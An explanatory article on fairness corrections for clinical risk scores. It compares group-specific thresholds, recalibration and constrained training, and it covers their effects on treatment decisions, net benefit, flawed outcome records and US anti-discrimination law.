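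| Recalibration within groups | The scale of the score | Scores, outcomes and groups | Yes, if the vendor shows scores |
| Group-specific thresholds | The cut-offs | Scores, outcomes and groups | Yes, if the vendor shows scores |
| Reject option classification | Decisions near the cut-off | Scores, outcomes and groups | Yes, if the vendor shows scores |
| Calibrated equalized odds | A random share of scores | Calibrated scores, outcomes and groups | Yes, if the vendor shows scores |

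Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, recommend threshold adjustment when a vendor supplies the model or when a hospital has validated a model and cannot easily retrain it. For teams that can retrain, they suggest reweighing as a reasonable first option because it needs little engineering, and constrained training if the team wants explicit control over the gap between groups. *The Impact of Bias Mitigation on Fairness and Accuracy* (2026), which concerns skin-lesion classifiers, likewise recommends post-processing where a team cannot see or change the full model. If the vendor provides only a yes/no flag, the hospital can randomise the flags but cannot use the other options.

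Health researchers have rarely used post-processing. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies published up to November 2022. Twenty-one changed the model's design, for instance by adding or removing race as an input, ten changed the training data, and nine changed the training procedure. Seven recalibrated the output, including one on the heart-disease scores that guide statin prescribing, and one used calibrated equalized odds. Most of the studies reported less bias afterwards, but none tested its remedy in a real clinical setting.

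### When correcting a finished model fails

The theoretical objection to post-processing is that a finished model may have discarded information that a fair rule needs. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives examples in which this loss ruins the post-processed predictor. Nathan Srebro, a co-author of the paper, was also one of the three people who introduced the post-processing method.

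In one version of their example, half of all patients have the outcome. Group membership matches the outcome 90% of the time (most patients in group 1 have it and most in group 0 don't), and a test result matches it 80% of the time. Among patients with the same outcome, the test result is unrelated to group. A model trained to minimize yes/no errors ignores the test and flags everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0, so its output contains only group membership. An equalized-odds rule based on that output can only flag everybody, nobody or the same random share of each group, and it is wrong half the time. A rule based on the test alone would satisfy equalized odds and be wrong only 20% of the time.

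The yes/no output causes the damage here. A model that reported correct probabilities for the same patients would give 97% to those in group 1 with a positive test and 69% to those with a negative one. In group 0, it would give 31% and 3%. Thresholds of 80% for group 1 and 20% for group 0 would flag exactly the patients with a positive test, so post-processing would recover the better rule.

Using probabilities is not enough, however, if the model is too simple. Suppose the model can use only one input. Group membership is the best one, so the model again leaves out the test, and its corrected predictions are no better than chance, with a squared error of 0.25. A fair one-input model would use the test and have a squared error of 0.16. Bedside scores with a handful of inputs are similarly restricted, although insurance type would rarely predict readmission better than every clinical measurement.

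Woodworth and colleagues concluded that parity has to be enforced during training. But they also proved that learning the best yes/no classifier under equalized odds is computationally hard, and they proposed a looser criterion that makes training feasible. Their statistical procedure still includes a post-processing step. It trains a classifier under an approximate constraint on one part of the data, then uses another part to correct the remaining gap between groups.

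### Unprocessing

The examples prove that post-processing can fail badly, but not that it does so on real data. Cruz and Hardt tested whether it does by training and evaluating 11,000 models. They mainly used five prediction tasks from a US census survey, each with four racial groups and 0.6 to 2.3 million records, but also included a national survey of medical spending. On each census task, they ran 20 methods 50 times each, with different settings. Four of the methods were ordinary learning algorithms, and the other 16 combined such an algorithm with a fairness method that changes the data or the training.

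They argued that earlier comparisons had been unfair to post-processing. Researchers usually required post-processing to reach exact parity but allowed other methods to leave a gap between groups, which sacrifices less accuracy. They also compared methods built on models of different quality. If a vendor offered the invented hospital a "fair" model that outperformed its current model with adjusted thresholds, the advantage might come from a better way of achieving parity or simply from a better underlying score.

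The hospital can distinguish between these explanations by unprocessing the vendor's fair model, which means choosing new thresholds for each group to maximise accuracy without any parity requirement. The resulting accuracy shows how good the underlying score is. If the hospital's own score is more accurate on this test, the hospital can set thresholds on it that leave the same gap in error rates between groups as the vendor's model, then compare the two. If the vendor's score is more accurate, the hospital can apply thresholds to that score instead.

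Cruz and Hardt unprocessed all 1,000 models on each census task. They picked the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy on validation data, computed its best group-specific thresholds for every permitted gap between groups in steps of 0.01, and tested the results on new records. On all five tasks, this single model with adjusted thresholds matched or beat the other models at every level of parity, within the margin of error. The same held when they used only the two largest racial groups, and on the medical-spending data.

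On three of the five tasks in these experiments, the most accurate underlying score came from a model that used a fairness method, so training for fairness helped by improving the score. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computation may be part of the reason, since exponentiated gradient reduction took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary version of the same model.

Cruz and Hardt's study is strong evidence that a team with a good score and plenty of tabular data does not need constrained training to reach parity. But even their smallest census task left about 120,000 records for setting thresholds, far more than most hospitals have. They did not test images or text, and they think their tabular scores were probably close to optimal, the condition under which theory already favours post-processing.

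### Seven methods on health data

Dang, Campello and colleagues (2025) reported a less favourable result in *Empirical Comparison of Post-processing Debiasing Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers in Healthcare*. They compared seven post-processing methods on eight datasets, four of them medical (diabetes, heart disease, medical spending and depression). They tested 17 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, using logistic regression, boosted decision trees and neural networks.

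Equalized-odds post-processing greatly reduced the gaps in both error rates but substantially lowered performance. Two other methods better balanced narrowing the gaps with preserving performance. Reject option classification narrowed the gaps with almost no loss of balanced accuracy. Population sensitivity-guided threshold adjustment, which Dang proposed in an earlier paper on depression, preserved performance slightly better than reject option classification but narrowed the gaps less. The F1-score, which combines the true positive rate with the share of flags that are correct, fell under all seven methods. Calibrated equalized odds did not reduce the gap in true positive rates on average, and it widened the combined gap.

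The two better-balanced methods also use group-specific thresholds. Sensitivity-guided adjustment lowers the disadvantaged group's threshold until its true positive rate reaches that of the whole population. At the invented hospital the overall rate is 190 of 300, or 0.63, so the Medicaid group would rise from 0.55 to 0.63 and the commercial group would stay at 0.80. The method's drawbacks are small partly because it leaves the groups well short of parity.

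Equalized-odds post-processing was also at a disadvantage unrelated to its criterion. Dang and colleagues used the AIF360 version, which works from yes/no labels and would cost the invented hospital 930 instead of 885. AIF360's reject option classification uses scores and searches for the band with the best balanced accuracy, one of the measures the study used to judge it. Some of the reported difference in performance therefore probably reflects the software.

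The average ranking of the methods can also reverse when outcomes are rare, as they often are in medicine. Dang and colleagues tested whether each method outperformed a crude baseline that achieves parity by progressively degrading the model's predictions. Equalized-odds post-processing and calibrated equalized odds passed this test most often in medical datasets with very unbalanced outcomes and few patients in the disadvantaged group. GSTAR, a more elaborate threshold method, performed poorly on these datasets, probably because it has to estimate the distribution of scores in a group with little data.

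Adjusting for one attribute can worsen fairness for another. When Dang and colleagues applied reject option classification to one attribute, the equalized-odds gap for a different attribute grew in 36.1% of cases, and the gap in true positive rates grew in 11.1%. With sensitivity-guided adjustment, the equalized-odds gap grew in 18.1% of cases. Equalized-odds post-processing more often reduced the gaps for other attributes. Large harmful effects were more common in the medical datasets, where the sensitive attributes were more often negatively correlated.

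These side effects occur because a lower threshold helps only the patients whose scores lie just below the old one. If most of the Medicaid patients scoring between 0.15 and 0.20 were women, lowering their threshold to 0.15 would catch more returning women than men and could create a new gap between the sexes. A hospital that adjusts thresholds by insurance type should therefore recheck its error rates by race, sex and age.

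### Thresholds against retraining in opioid treatment

Dang and colleagues compared post-processing methods only with one another. Wang and colleagues used 366,825 episodes of outpatient treatment for opioid addiction in the United States to compare thresholds with retraining. Their models predicted which patients would drop out early, so that clinics could offer reminders, counselling or transport. The models ranked patients only moderately well, with areas under the curve between 0.66 and 0.69.

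Without adjustment, the models wrongly predicted dropout far more often for Black patients than for White patients. The gap in false positive rates, in percentage points, was:

| Method | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 29.7 | 25.3 | 26.8 | 28.3 |
| Reweighing | 1.4 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Constrained training | 1.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 | Not compatible |
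| Threshold optimizer | 0.6 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 19.9 |

Black patients dropped out more often (60% compared with 53%), but the gap in false alarms was much larger. Reweighing, which removes the difference in base rates from the training data, suits this situation. Leaving race and the other sensitive attributes out of the inputs hardly changed overall performance and did not remove the gaps.

The threshold optimizer left the smallest gap for each of the three conventional models. It also brought true positive rates closest together, raising the ratio of the lower group's rate to the higher group's from about 70% to at least 98%. For the neural network, it did much worse than reweighing. When the neural network predicted whether patients would stay in treatment for more than 180 days, the optimizer widened the racial gap in false positive rates to 14.9 points and left a 37.2-point gap between age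 groups.

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the neural network's tendency to give scores close to 0 or 1, so that moving a threshold changes few classifications. That cannot be the whole explanation if the tool could randomise decisions, because randomisation can equalise error rates across groups on the data used to set the rule, even when the model outputs only yes or no. Either the tool was limited to fixed thresholds, or a rule that worked on the validation data failed on the test data.

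Reducing the racial gap did not always improve decisions. The threshold optimizer often narrowed the gap by increasing false alarms for White patients, and in some cases error rates worsened for both groups. Reweighing and constrained training had the same problem. A clinic comparing these methods needs each group's error rates before and after adjustment, because the gap alone could make a harmful change look like an improvement.

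### Programmes with a fixed number of places

The most encouraging results for group-specific thresholds come from programmes that can help only a set number of people. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied four of them in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. The closest to medicine was a mental health outreach programme in Johnson County, Kansas, with room for 500 people at risk of returning to jail. The others involved housing inspections in San Jose, 10,000 places for students in El Salvador at risk of dropping out, and help for 1,000 school crowdfunding projects.

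Rodolfa and colleagues lowered the threshold in one group and raised it in the other until both had the same true positive rate, while keeping the total number of places fixed. They measured precision, the share of selected people or projects that had the outcome. They chose thresholds using data from one period and tested them on data from a later one.

Before adjustment, the true positive rate in the jail programme was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and the disparities were even larger among the students. The new thresholds greatly reduced the disparities in all four settings, while precision changed by no more than one percentage point. Choosing the best model separately for each group gave no further benefit. Results were less stable for Hispanic people in the jail programme, who made up about 11% of each cohort.

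The same procedure works well at the invented hospital. If the nurse can still make only 490 calls and the ROC curves are straight between their known points, equalizing true positive rates gives both groups a rate of about 0.65, with roughly 179 calls to commercial patients and 311 to Medicaid patients. The nurse reaches about 196 returning patients instead of 190, so precision rises slightly, from 38.8% to 39.9%. But she now reaches only 65 of the 100 returning commercial patients, down from 80, which shows that when places are fixed, one group can lose substantially even if precision stays stable.

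### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the teams set different fairness requirements. Rodolfa and colleagues equalised only true positive rates, which avoids the deliberate loss of accuracy that equalized odds can impose on the group whose members the model ranks more accurately. Cruz and Hardt studied equalized odds and compared methods that left the same gap between groups, whereas Dang and colleagues compared methods that left gaps of different sizes.

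The quality of the score also matters. The best census scores probably retained most of the useful information in the record, information that is deliberately removed in Woodworth's examples. Medical images may be harder to work with than tables. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues tested nine methods and found that those that achieved parity between groups did so by worsening performance for every group. They advised investigating the cause of the bias in the data where possible. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* (2026) also ties the choice of method to the mechanism behind the disparity.

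Sample size can determine whether a correction still works on new patients. Agrawal, Pfisterer and colleagues (2020) found that methods for reducing bias often fail to generalise beyond the data used to set them. Cruz and Hardt had over 100,000 validation records for each census task, while the German credit dataset, one of the non-medical datasets Dang and colleagues used, has only 1,000 in total.

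Recalibrating the Medicaid scores is the sensible first step for the invented hospital, because the vendor controls the model and the records show that those scores understate risk. The hospital can then measure the remaining gap and ask the vendor for better inputs, since recalibration will not raise the Medicaid group's lower ROC curve. It would need a specific reason to equalise false-alarm rates as well, because doing so would disadvantage commercial patients and a false alarm leads only to a harmless phone call.

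## What changed thresholds do to treatment decisions

Error rates are measured across groups, but hospitals apply a threshold to each patient individually. A badly set threshold for a hospital's phone calls wastes part of a nurse's day, while one for surgery, a catheter or years of medication harms the patient. For these treatments, doctors need a medical reason to treat at one level of risk and not at another.

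### When treatment is worth its harms

Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the outcome, or would develop it, and H the harm of treating a patient who would not. A patient with risk p can expect to gain

p × B − (1 − p) × H

from treatment. The gain is positive when

p > H / (H + B)

and this ratio is the treatment threshold. The invented hospital's weights (H = 1, B = 5) give one in six, as before, and UTICalc's 2% implies that the benefit is 49 times the harm.

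Suppose a preventive drug has H = 3 and B = 37, which gives a threshold of 3/40, or 7.5%. The scores are calibrated, and the drug works equally well in groups a and b. To equalise error rates, a clinic sets the threshold at 5% for group a and 10% for group b. A patient in group a with a 6% risk gets the drug, although the expected gain is 0.06 × 37 − 0.94 × 3 = −0.6. A patient in group b with a 9% risk does not get it, although the expected gain would be +0.6. If there are 100 such patients in each group, the clinic treats the 100 in group a, of whom 6 would have become ill without the drug. With a single threshold of 7.5%, it would instead treat the 100 in group b, of whom 9 would have become ill. No values of H and B justify this pair of thresholds, because any values that justify treatment at a 6% risk also justify it at 9%.

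Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved the general version for decisions about detaining defendants before trial. They defined the value of a decision rule as the average of d × (p − c), where d is 1 if the court detains the person and 0 if not, p is the person's risk given everything known about them, and c is the cost of detention relative to the crime it would prevent. Detaining someone raises this average if p is above c and lowers it if p is below c. Group membership does not appear in the expression, so the best rule is a single threshold at c. A single threshold is also best when the number of detention places is fixed. If the rule must also equalise false positive rates, the best rule generally uses a different risk threshold for each group.

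One analysis used data on 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and assumed that the court detains 30% of them. Compared with using a single threshold for all defendants, equalising false positive rates raised violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7%. But the single threshold detained 31% of the black defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, compared with 14% of the white ones.

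The argument for a single threshold is stronger in medicine than in court. A defendant always gains from a higher detention threshold for his group, while other people bear the risk. With most treatments, the benefit and the harm fall on the same person, so the patient in group b at 9% risk is worse off when the group's threshold rises to 10%.

The argument assumes that patients with the same risk benefit equally from the drug. If its side effects were half as harmful in group a, that group's threshold should be 1.5/38.5, or 3.9%. The argument also applies to actual risk rather than the score. If patients in group a with a score of 5% actually have a 7.5% risk, their score threshold should be 5%. A lower Medicaid threshold therefore helps at the invented hospital, where the score understates Medicaid patients' risk.

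### Why calibrated scores give unequal error rates

Two short derivations show why calibration conflicts with equal error rates when base rates differ. The proof in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* concerns average scores. Let x be a group's average score among patients without the outcome, and y its average among patients with it. If the score is calibrated, the average over the whole group equals the base rate p:

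(1 − p) × x + p × y = p

Rearranging gives

x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p)

Two groups with the same x and the same y must therefore have the same base rate, unless the score is perfect, with x = 0 and y = 1. With the invented hospital's base rates of 10% and 20%, a calibrated score that averaged 0.40 among returning patients in both groups would have to average 0.067 among non-returning commercial patients and 0.15 among non-returning Medicaid patients. The same paper proves that a score can come close to meeting all the conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect.

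Chouldechova derived a similar result for flags. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged patients who have the outcome. Then

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

For the hospital's commercial group, this gives 1/9 × 180/80 × 0.80 = 0.20, which matches the records. If flags were equally reliable in the Medicaid group and caught the same 80% of returning patients, the false positive rate there would be 1/4 × 180/80 × 0.80 = 0.45. No threshold or model can change this as long as the base rates differ.

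Group-specific thresholds leave the score calibrated, so a score of 8% means the same risk in both groups but leads to treatment in only one of them. If a team instead trains the model to equalise error rates and uses a single threshold of 7.5%, that threshold corresponds to a different actual risk in each group.

### Statins and the cardiology guideline

Statins, which lower cholesterol, are a good test because a national guideline sets the thresholds for prescribing them. In 2019, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association advised doctors to consider a statin when a patient's ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke exceeds 7.5%, and a high-intensity statin when it exceeds 20%. They based these thresholds on randomised trials that compared the drugs' benefits with their side effects. Doctors estimated the risk with the pooled cohort equations, which have separate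 versions for Black women, white women, Black men and white men.

A Stanford team examined whether equalized odds is compatible with these thresholds. It pooled six long-running cohort studies covering 25,619 people aged 40 to 79 who had no serious heart disease and were not taking statins. The team compared three versions of a risk model: an ordinary logistic regression that included race and sex, the same model recalibrated within each of four groups defined by race and sex, and a version whose training penalised differences in error rates at 7.5% and 20%.

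For each version, the team estimated the actual risk of patients whose score was exactly at a guideline threshold. The reported calibration errors imply these figures for all groups together:

| Version | Actual risk at a score of 7.5% | Actual risk at a score of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 6.3% | 19.4% |
| Recalibrated by group | 7.6% | 20.0% |
| Penalty for unequal error rates | 4.2% | 43.6% |

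A doctor who followed the guideline with the penalised model would start considering statins at an actual risk of about 4% and reserve high-intensity treatment for patients with an actual risk above 44%, although few patients score that high and the 95% interval for the second figure is 33% to 54%. The penalised model ranked patients almost as well as the ordinary one (area under the curve of 0.822, against 0.827), so a hospital that checked only the ranking would miss the problem. The four groups' error rates moved closer together but did not become equal, and at the 7.5% threshold the standard deviation of their false positive rates fell from 0.094 to 0.054.

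Recalibration instead widened the spread in the groups' miss rates from 0.020 to 0.038, although it brought scores in every group closer to actual risk at 7.5%. At 20%, it failed for some groups. Black men with a score of 20% had an actual risk of about 17% before recalibration and about 27% afterwards. The team suggested that the recalibration data, 2,562 people across all four groups, included too few high-risk patients.

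This experiment tested a training penalty, not group-specific thresholds. The team chose the penalty because they expected it to balance calibration and parity better than post-processing would. Separate thresholds on a calibrated score would not distort the whole scale as the penalty did, but treatment would still start at a different actual risk in each group, which the guideline does not allow for.

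The guideline has since changed. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *New guidelines expand use of drugs to lower cholesterol*, reports that the same two organisations now recommend cholesterol-lowering drugs from a ten-year risk of 5% and suggest considering them from 3%. He also reports that the new guideline recommends these drugs for 87.5 million Americans, 56% of those aged 30 to 79. Carter (2026), in *Hyperlipidemia*, lists a newer risk equation, PREVENT, alongside the pooled cohort equations. The Stanford figures therefore apply to the older thresholds, and a clinic following the new guideline needs to check calibration at 3% and 5% with whichever equation it uses.

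In the formula above, lowering the threshold from 7.5% to 5% raises the implied ratio of benefit to harm from about 12 to 19. Experts can evidently disagree by that much about the right threshold, so small differences between groups may be medically defensible. But the revision lowered the threshold for everyone, whereas parity would lower it for one group and perhaps raise it for another.

### Measuring the effect as net benefit

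Net benefit puts true and false positives on one scale, using the treatment threshold t to set their relative weight:

net benefit = p × TPR − (1 − p) × FPR × t / (1 − t)

At the invented hospital, t is one in six, so a false alarm cancels a fifth of a useful call. The three rules computed earlier give:

| Rule | Commercial | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all | 0.044 | 0.086 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.044 | 0.102 |
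| Equalized odds | 0.021 | 0.102 |

A net benefit of 0.044 is worth as much as 44 useful calls per 1,000 patients with no false alarms.

In 2022, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the cohort study, applied this kind of measure to statins in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*. They used insurance claims from 2007 to 2019 for patients aged 40 to 75 and assumed that a moderate-intensity statin cuts every patient's risk by the same proportion, 27.5%. The drug would then lower risk by about 2.5 percentage points for a patient at 9% risk and about 1.7 for a patient at 6%. A treatment threshold of 7.5% implies that the drug's harms cancel out a reduction of about 2.1 points, so only the patient at 9% benefits overall.

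One study trained models with increasingly strong penalties for unequal error rates. The strongest penalties made the error rates nearly equal, but they reduced net benefit for every racial and ethnic group studied (Asian, Black, Hispanic, White and other) at both guideline thresholds. They did so by pulling everyone's score towards the average, which overstated risk for low-risk patients and understated it for high-risk ones. Mild penalties did little harm and sometimes improved calibration, because the model trained without a penalty slightly overstated risk.

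Pfohl and colleagues then moved each group's threshold to the score matching the intended actual risk. This recovered most of the lost net benefit, but the gaps in error rates returned, in some cases wider than under the ordinary model. After such corrections, no fairness method gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training on the whole population.

This is good evidence against strong parity penalties for statins. It also supports group-specific thresholds when they correct a score that is wrong by different amounts in different groups. The result depends on three assumptions that a hospital would need to check: recorded outcomes are equally reliable in every group, patients with the same risk value treatment in the same way, and the clinic has room for everyone above the threshold. The first assumption is doubtful for claims data, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer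 diagnoses on record.

### The urinary-infection calculator

Anderson and colleagues compared two versions of UTICalc, a deployed calculator. The first version used race, coded as Black or nonblack, as one of five inputs. A 2022 version replaced race with history of urinary infection and duration of fever. The study did not test group-specific thresholds, and both versions recommend a catheter at 2% and antibiotics at 5% for every child. It is relevant to thresholds only because it shows what happened to decisions and estimated outcomes when the gap in true positive rates narrowed.

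The gap between Black and nonblack children fell from 0.44 to 0.14. Recommendations changed for 77 of the 292 children in the test data. Among Black children, 27 newly qualified for a catheter and 7 no longer did. Among nonblack children, 8 newly qualified and 35 no longer did. The average expected utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, barely changed, from 0.9504 to 0.9499. The difference in expected utility between the groups shrank from 0.015 to 0.007, which was not statistically significant.

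Anderson and colleagues conclude that fairer predictions need not produce fairer outcomes. That is plausible, but their method was likely to show only a small change in utility. They set the utilities so that using a catheter and not using one are equally good at a 2% risk of infection. When a child's predicted risk moves from just below 2% to just above it, the recommendation changes but the utility barely does. The utilities are also based on medical bills, with an emergency visit costing $900 or $1,300, a catheter $23.67 and an antibiotic about $4. A missed infection is counted as the cost of a second visit and the antibiotic. The calculation leaves out the discomfort of a catheter and any lasting damage from an untreated infection.

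The study also computes expected utility from the calculator's own predictions rather than the children's actual outcomes. Recalibrating the predictions did not change the result, but the sample is small. The standard deviations of the two gaps in true positive rates, 0.34 and 0.19, suggest that the estimates depend on very few infected children.

### Patients who lose so that the rates match

Equalized odds roughly halves the net benefit for commercially insured patients at the invented hospital, from 0.044 to 0.021, and Medicaid patients gain no more than they would under equal opportunity. This is the levelling down described earlier, which results from holding every group to the lowest ROC curve. A clinician would have to tell some commercially insured patients that the hospital chose to identify their risk less accurately than it could have.

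Equal opportunity avoids this at the invented hospital because it moves only the Medicaid threshold, which was too high. When the score is accurate, however, equal opportunity can harm the group it is supposed to help. In the earlier example with exact scores, the nurse would have to call 480 of the lower-risk group's 800 patients at 10% risk to match the other group's true positive rate of 0.80. She would reach 48 more returning patients but also raise 432 more false alarms. If a miss counts as much as five false alarms, the group's net benefit would fall from 0.056 to 0.018. If the intervention were a drug or a biopsy, those 432 people would be exposed to its harms.

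How much a changed threshold matters depends on what a false positive does to the patient. Chouldechova considered a policy that gives flagged defendants a harsher penalty, and measured the resulting disparity as the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in flag rates. She noted that being flagged can also help someone, as when probation officers use a score to decide whom to support.

Under equal opportunity, the hospital's false positive rate is 16 percentage points higher for Medicaid patients than for commercially insured patients. This matters little when a flag leads only to a phone call. If a flag led to an invasive test, there would be 16 more invasive tests per 100 healthy Medicaid patients than per 100 healthy commercially insured patients, and the hospital would have good reason to reject the rule.

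### Care that depends on a coin

Under the equalized-odds rule computed earlier, a commercial patient above the threshold has a 90% chance of a call and one below it a 15% chance. If the rule instead decided treatment, with the same weights and accurate scores, a patient at 40% risk would expect to gain 0.40 × 5 − 0.60 × 1 = 1.4 from being treated. A 10% chance of refusal would reduce that expected gain by 0.14. A patient at 5% risk would expect to lose 0.70 from treatment, so a 15% chance of receiving it would mean an expected loss of 0.105. Randomizing does no expected harm only to a patient exactly at the treatment threshold, for whom both options are equally good.

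The doctor also has no medical explanation to give when two patients with identical records get different care, and neither patient could have done anything to change the result. The rule is easy to defeat if the software makes a new random draw at each assessment. A patient below the threshold who is assessed twice then has a 28% chance of at least one flag instead of 15%.

These objections apply mainly to equalized odds. Fixed thresholds are enough for equal opportunity, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues show they are also enough to equalise false positive rates alone when risk varies smoothly across patients. A coin flip that only chooses between two neighbouring thresholds affects a narrow band of patients with similar risks and does little harm.

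Random selection is also easier to defend for outreach than for treatment. If a nurse has time for 50 calls and 100 patients have about the same risk, a lottery gives each patient the same chance of a call. But when a drug isn't in short supply, withholding it at random from a high-risk patient doesn't help anyone else get treated.

### What error rates cannot reveal

A more basic problem with parity of error rates is that you can't tell from the rates whether a score was unfair to begin with. Hardt and colleagues proved this by constructing two imaginary populations that have identical statistics but call for different moral judgements. In each, half the people belong to group A = 1 and half to A = −1, and the outcome Y is either 1 or −1.

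In the profiling population, the outcome Y depends directly on group membership. About 88% of group 1 have Y = 1, compared with 12% of the other group. A measurement X₂ equals Y plus random noise, so it is related to group membership only through Y. The most accurate score is X₂ + A, which adds one point to the measurement for members of group 1 and subtracts one point for members of the other group.

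In the risk-factor population, the outcome depends only on a measured factor, X₃, and the two groups have different levels of X₃. Hardt and colleagues suggest wealth as an example for lending; a medical equivalent might be blood pressure. The most accurate score is X₃ itself, with no adjustment for group.

They chose the distribution of X₃ so that, within each group, it matches the distribution of X₂ + A in the profiling population. In both populations, a person with score r has Y = 1 with probability

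1 / (1 + e^(−2r))

whatever their group. Every combination of score, group and outcome is therefore equally common in the two populations. Any statistic based on those three quantities, including error rates and calibration, must come out the same.

Equalized odds also makes the same correction in both populations by subtracting A from the score. In the profiling population, this removes the points for group membership and leaves the measurement. In the risk-factor population, it gives people with the same blood pressure different scores because of their group. To know which effect the correction has, a hospital has to understand what the inputs mean and why the outcome differs between groups, because more data of the same kind will not show which case applies.

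Calibration does not prove that a score is fair either. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a malicious decision-maker who sorts black defendants into risk groups of 10%, 20% and 40% but gives every white defendant the white average of 20%. The score is calibrated for both groups, yet with a threshold of 30% the decision-maker detains no white defendants.

Suppose 80% of a group's patients have a 3% risk and 20% have an 18% risk, but a clinic's records are too thin to tell them apart. A calibrated score gives everyone 6%, so the clinic treats none of them at a threshold of 7.5%. If it lowered the group's threshold to 5%, it would treat all of them, unintentionally including the 80% for whom the drug does more harm than good. Better records would allow the clinic to treat only the 20% at higher risk.

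### When the recorded outcome is wrong

All these calculations assume the recorded outcome is true. If the hospital's records miss one in five Medicaid readmissions because those patients went to another hospital, then 250 Medicaid patients were readmitted, not 200. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, worked out what happens if the missing share is the same at every score.

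This error does not affect equal opportunity, because the recorded readmissions are still a fair sample of all readmissions, so the true positive rate computed from them is right. It does make the false positive rates unequal, because the patients counted as false alarms include some who returned elsewhere. Under the equalized-odds rule, the hospital counts 240 false alarms among 800 Medicaid patients, a rate of 0.30, which matches the other group's rate. About 37 or 38 of those 240 patients actually returned, so the true rate for Medicaid patients is about 203 of 750, or 0.27, while the other group's is 0.30.

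The missing readmissions also make calls look less worthwhile than they are. If the hospital stops calling when the recorded return rate falls to 16.7%, the true rate at that point is 20.8%. Recalibration would build the same error into the scores. Liao and Naghizadeh proved that when a parity requirement ties the groups' thresholds together, the best thresholds for both groups rise. The error therefore also affects patients whose records are accurate.

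Parity can nevertheless offer some protection against flawed records. In a simulation with the credit scores that Hardt and colleagues used, Liao and Naghizadeh left a growing share of black borrowers' repayments unrecorded. Even at fairly low error rates, the lender's most profitable rule without a parity requirement was to reject every black applicant, which none of the parity rules did. This seriously qualifies the argument for a single risk threshold, because that argument depends on accurate records behind the risk estimates.

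This protection depends on the type of recording error. If doctors mistakenly record the outcome for healthy patients in the advantaged group, false positive rates stay equal but true positive rates generally do not. The assumption that cases are equally likely to go unrecorded at every score is also doubtful in medicine, because doctors often find disease only in the patients they decide to test. If all 50 unrecorded Medicaid readmissions were among patients the model had not flagged, the true positive rate would be 110 of 250, or 0.44, rather than the recorded 0.55. Before changing any threshold, the hospital should check its patients against statewide discharge records to find missed readmissions.

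## What the law says about race and insurance type in a decision rule

Whether a hospital may use data about patients' race or insurance type depends largely on how it uses the data. Four uses need to be distinguished, because the law may allow a hospital the first but not the fourth.

| Act | At the invented hospital | Does the decision depend on the patient's group? |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing by group | Staff compare miss rates for commercial and Medicaid patients in past records | No |
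| Training with group data | The vendor reweighs its records or adds a parity constraint, and the finished model never sees insurance type | No |
| Choosing one threshold with group effects in mind | Staff lower the threshold for everyone because this narrows the gap in misses | No |
| Applying a threshold by group | The nurse phones Medicaid patients at a lower score than commercial patients | Yes |

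Only the last of the four acts, applying a different threshold to each group, is the method that Hardt and colleagues introduced. In the other three, two patients with the same record get the same decision. The legal treatment also depends on the attribute, since race receives the strictest scrutiny under American law, while insurance type is not a protected characteristic under federal civil-rights law.

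### One legal risk for another

American discrimination law recognises two main kinds of complaint. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, either openly or through a proxy chosen for that purpose, as when states used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. Disparate impact means applying a neutral-looking practice that harms a protected group more than others without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intends the harm.

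Suppose the invented hospital's two groups were white and Black patients instead of commercial and Medicaid patients. Its single threshold would miss 20% of the white patients who return and 45% of the Black patients who do, and a patient could cite those figures in an impact complaint. Lowering the threshold for Black patients would close the gap and reduce that legal risk, but it would create the risk of a treatment complaint. A white patient who scores just under the old threshold could object that a Black patient with the same score would have had a call.

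A developer might hope to avoid both disparate treatment and disparate impact by using race during training but withholding it from the finished model. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call such methods "disparate learning processes" and argue that they perform worse than explicit group-specific thresholds and may be no safer legally.

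Part of their argument is a proof that assumes a hospital has already fixed how many patients it will flag in each group. The hospital then does the most good by flagging the highest-risk patients in each group, which means setting a separate threshold for each group. A model without access to group membership either flags the same patients or flags some lower-risk patients in place of higher-risk ones.

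Leaving race out of a model's inputs may also achieve little. If the other inputs identify a patient's group exactly, a flexible model can still apply separate thresholds to each group. Lipton and colleagues consider such a rule no less legally suspect than one that uses race openly. They add that these methods give developers an incentive to include inputs that predict group membership but not the outcome.

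When the inputs only partly reveal a person's group, a group-blind correction can hurt members of the group it is meant to help. In a simulation of 2,000 job candidates, past hiring had depended only on experience. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, and women tended to have longer hair. An existing group-blind method nearly equalised hiring rates by rewarding long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with 12 or more years of experience and favoured some long-haired men with much less.

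A milder version appeared in real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme. The team had relabelled a quarter of the admitted women as rejected to simulate bias. The group-blind method changed 43 applicants from admitted to rejected, including 5 women. Without correction, the model admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate. The group-blind method could raise this to 77.6% at most. Separate thresholds for men and women raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to close to 100% if accuracy could fall by up to 1%.

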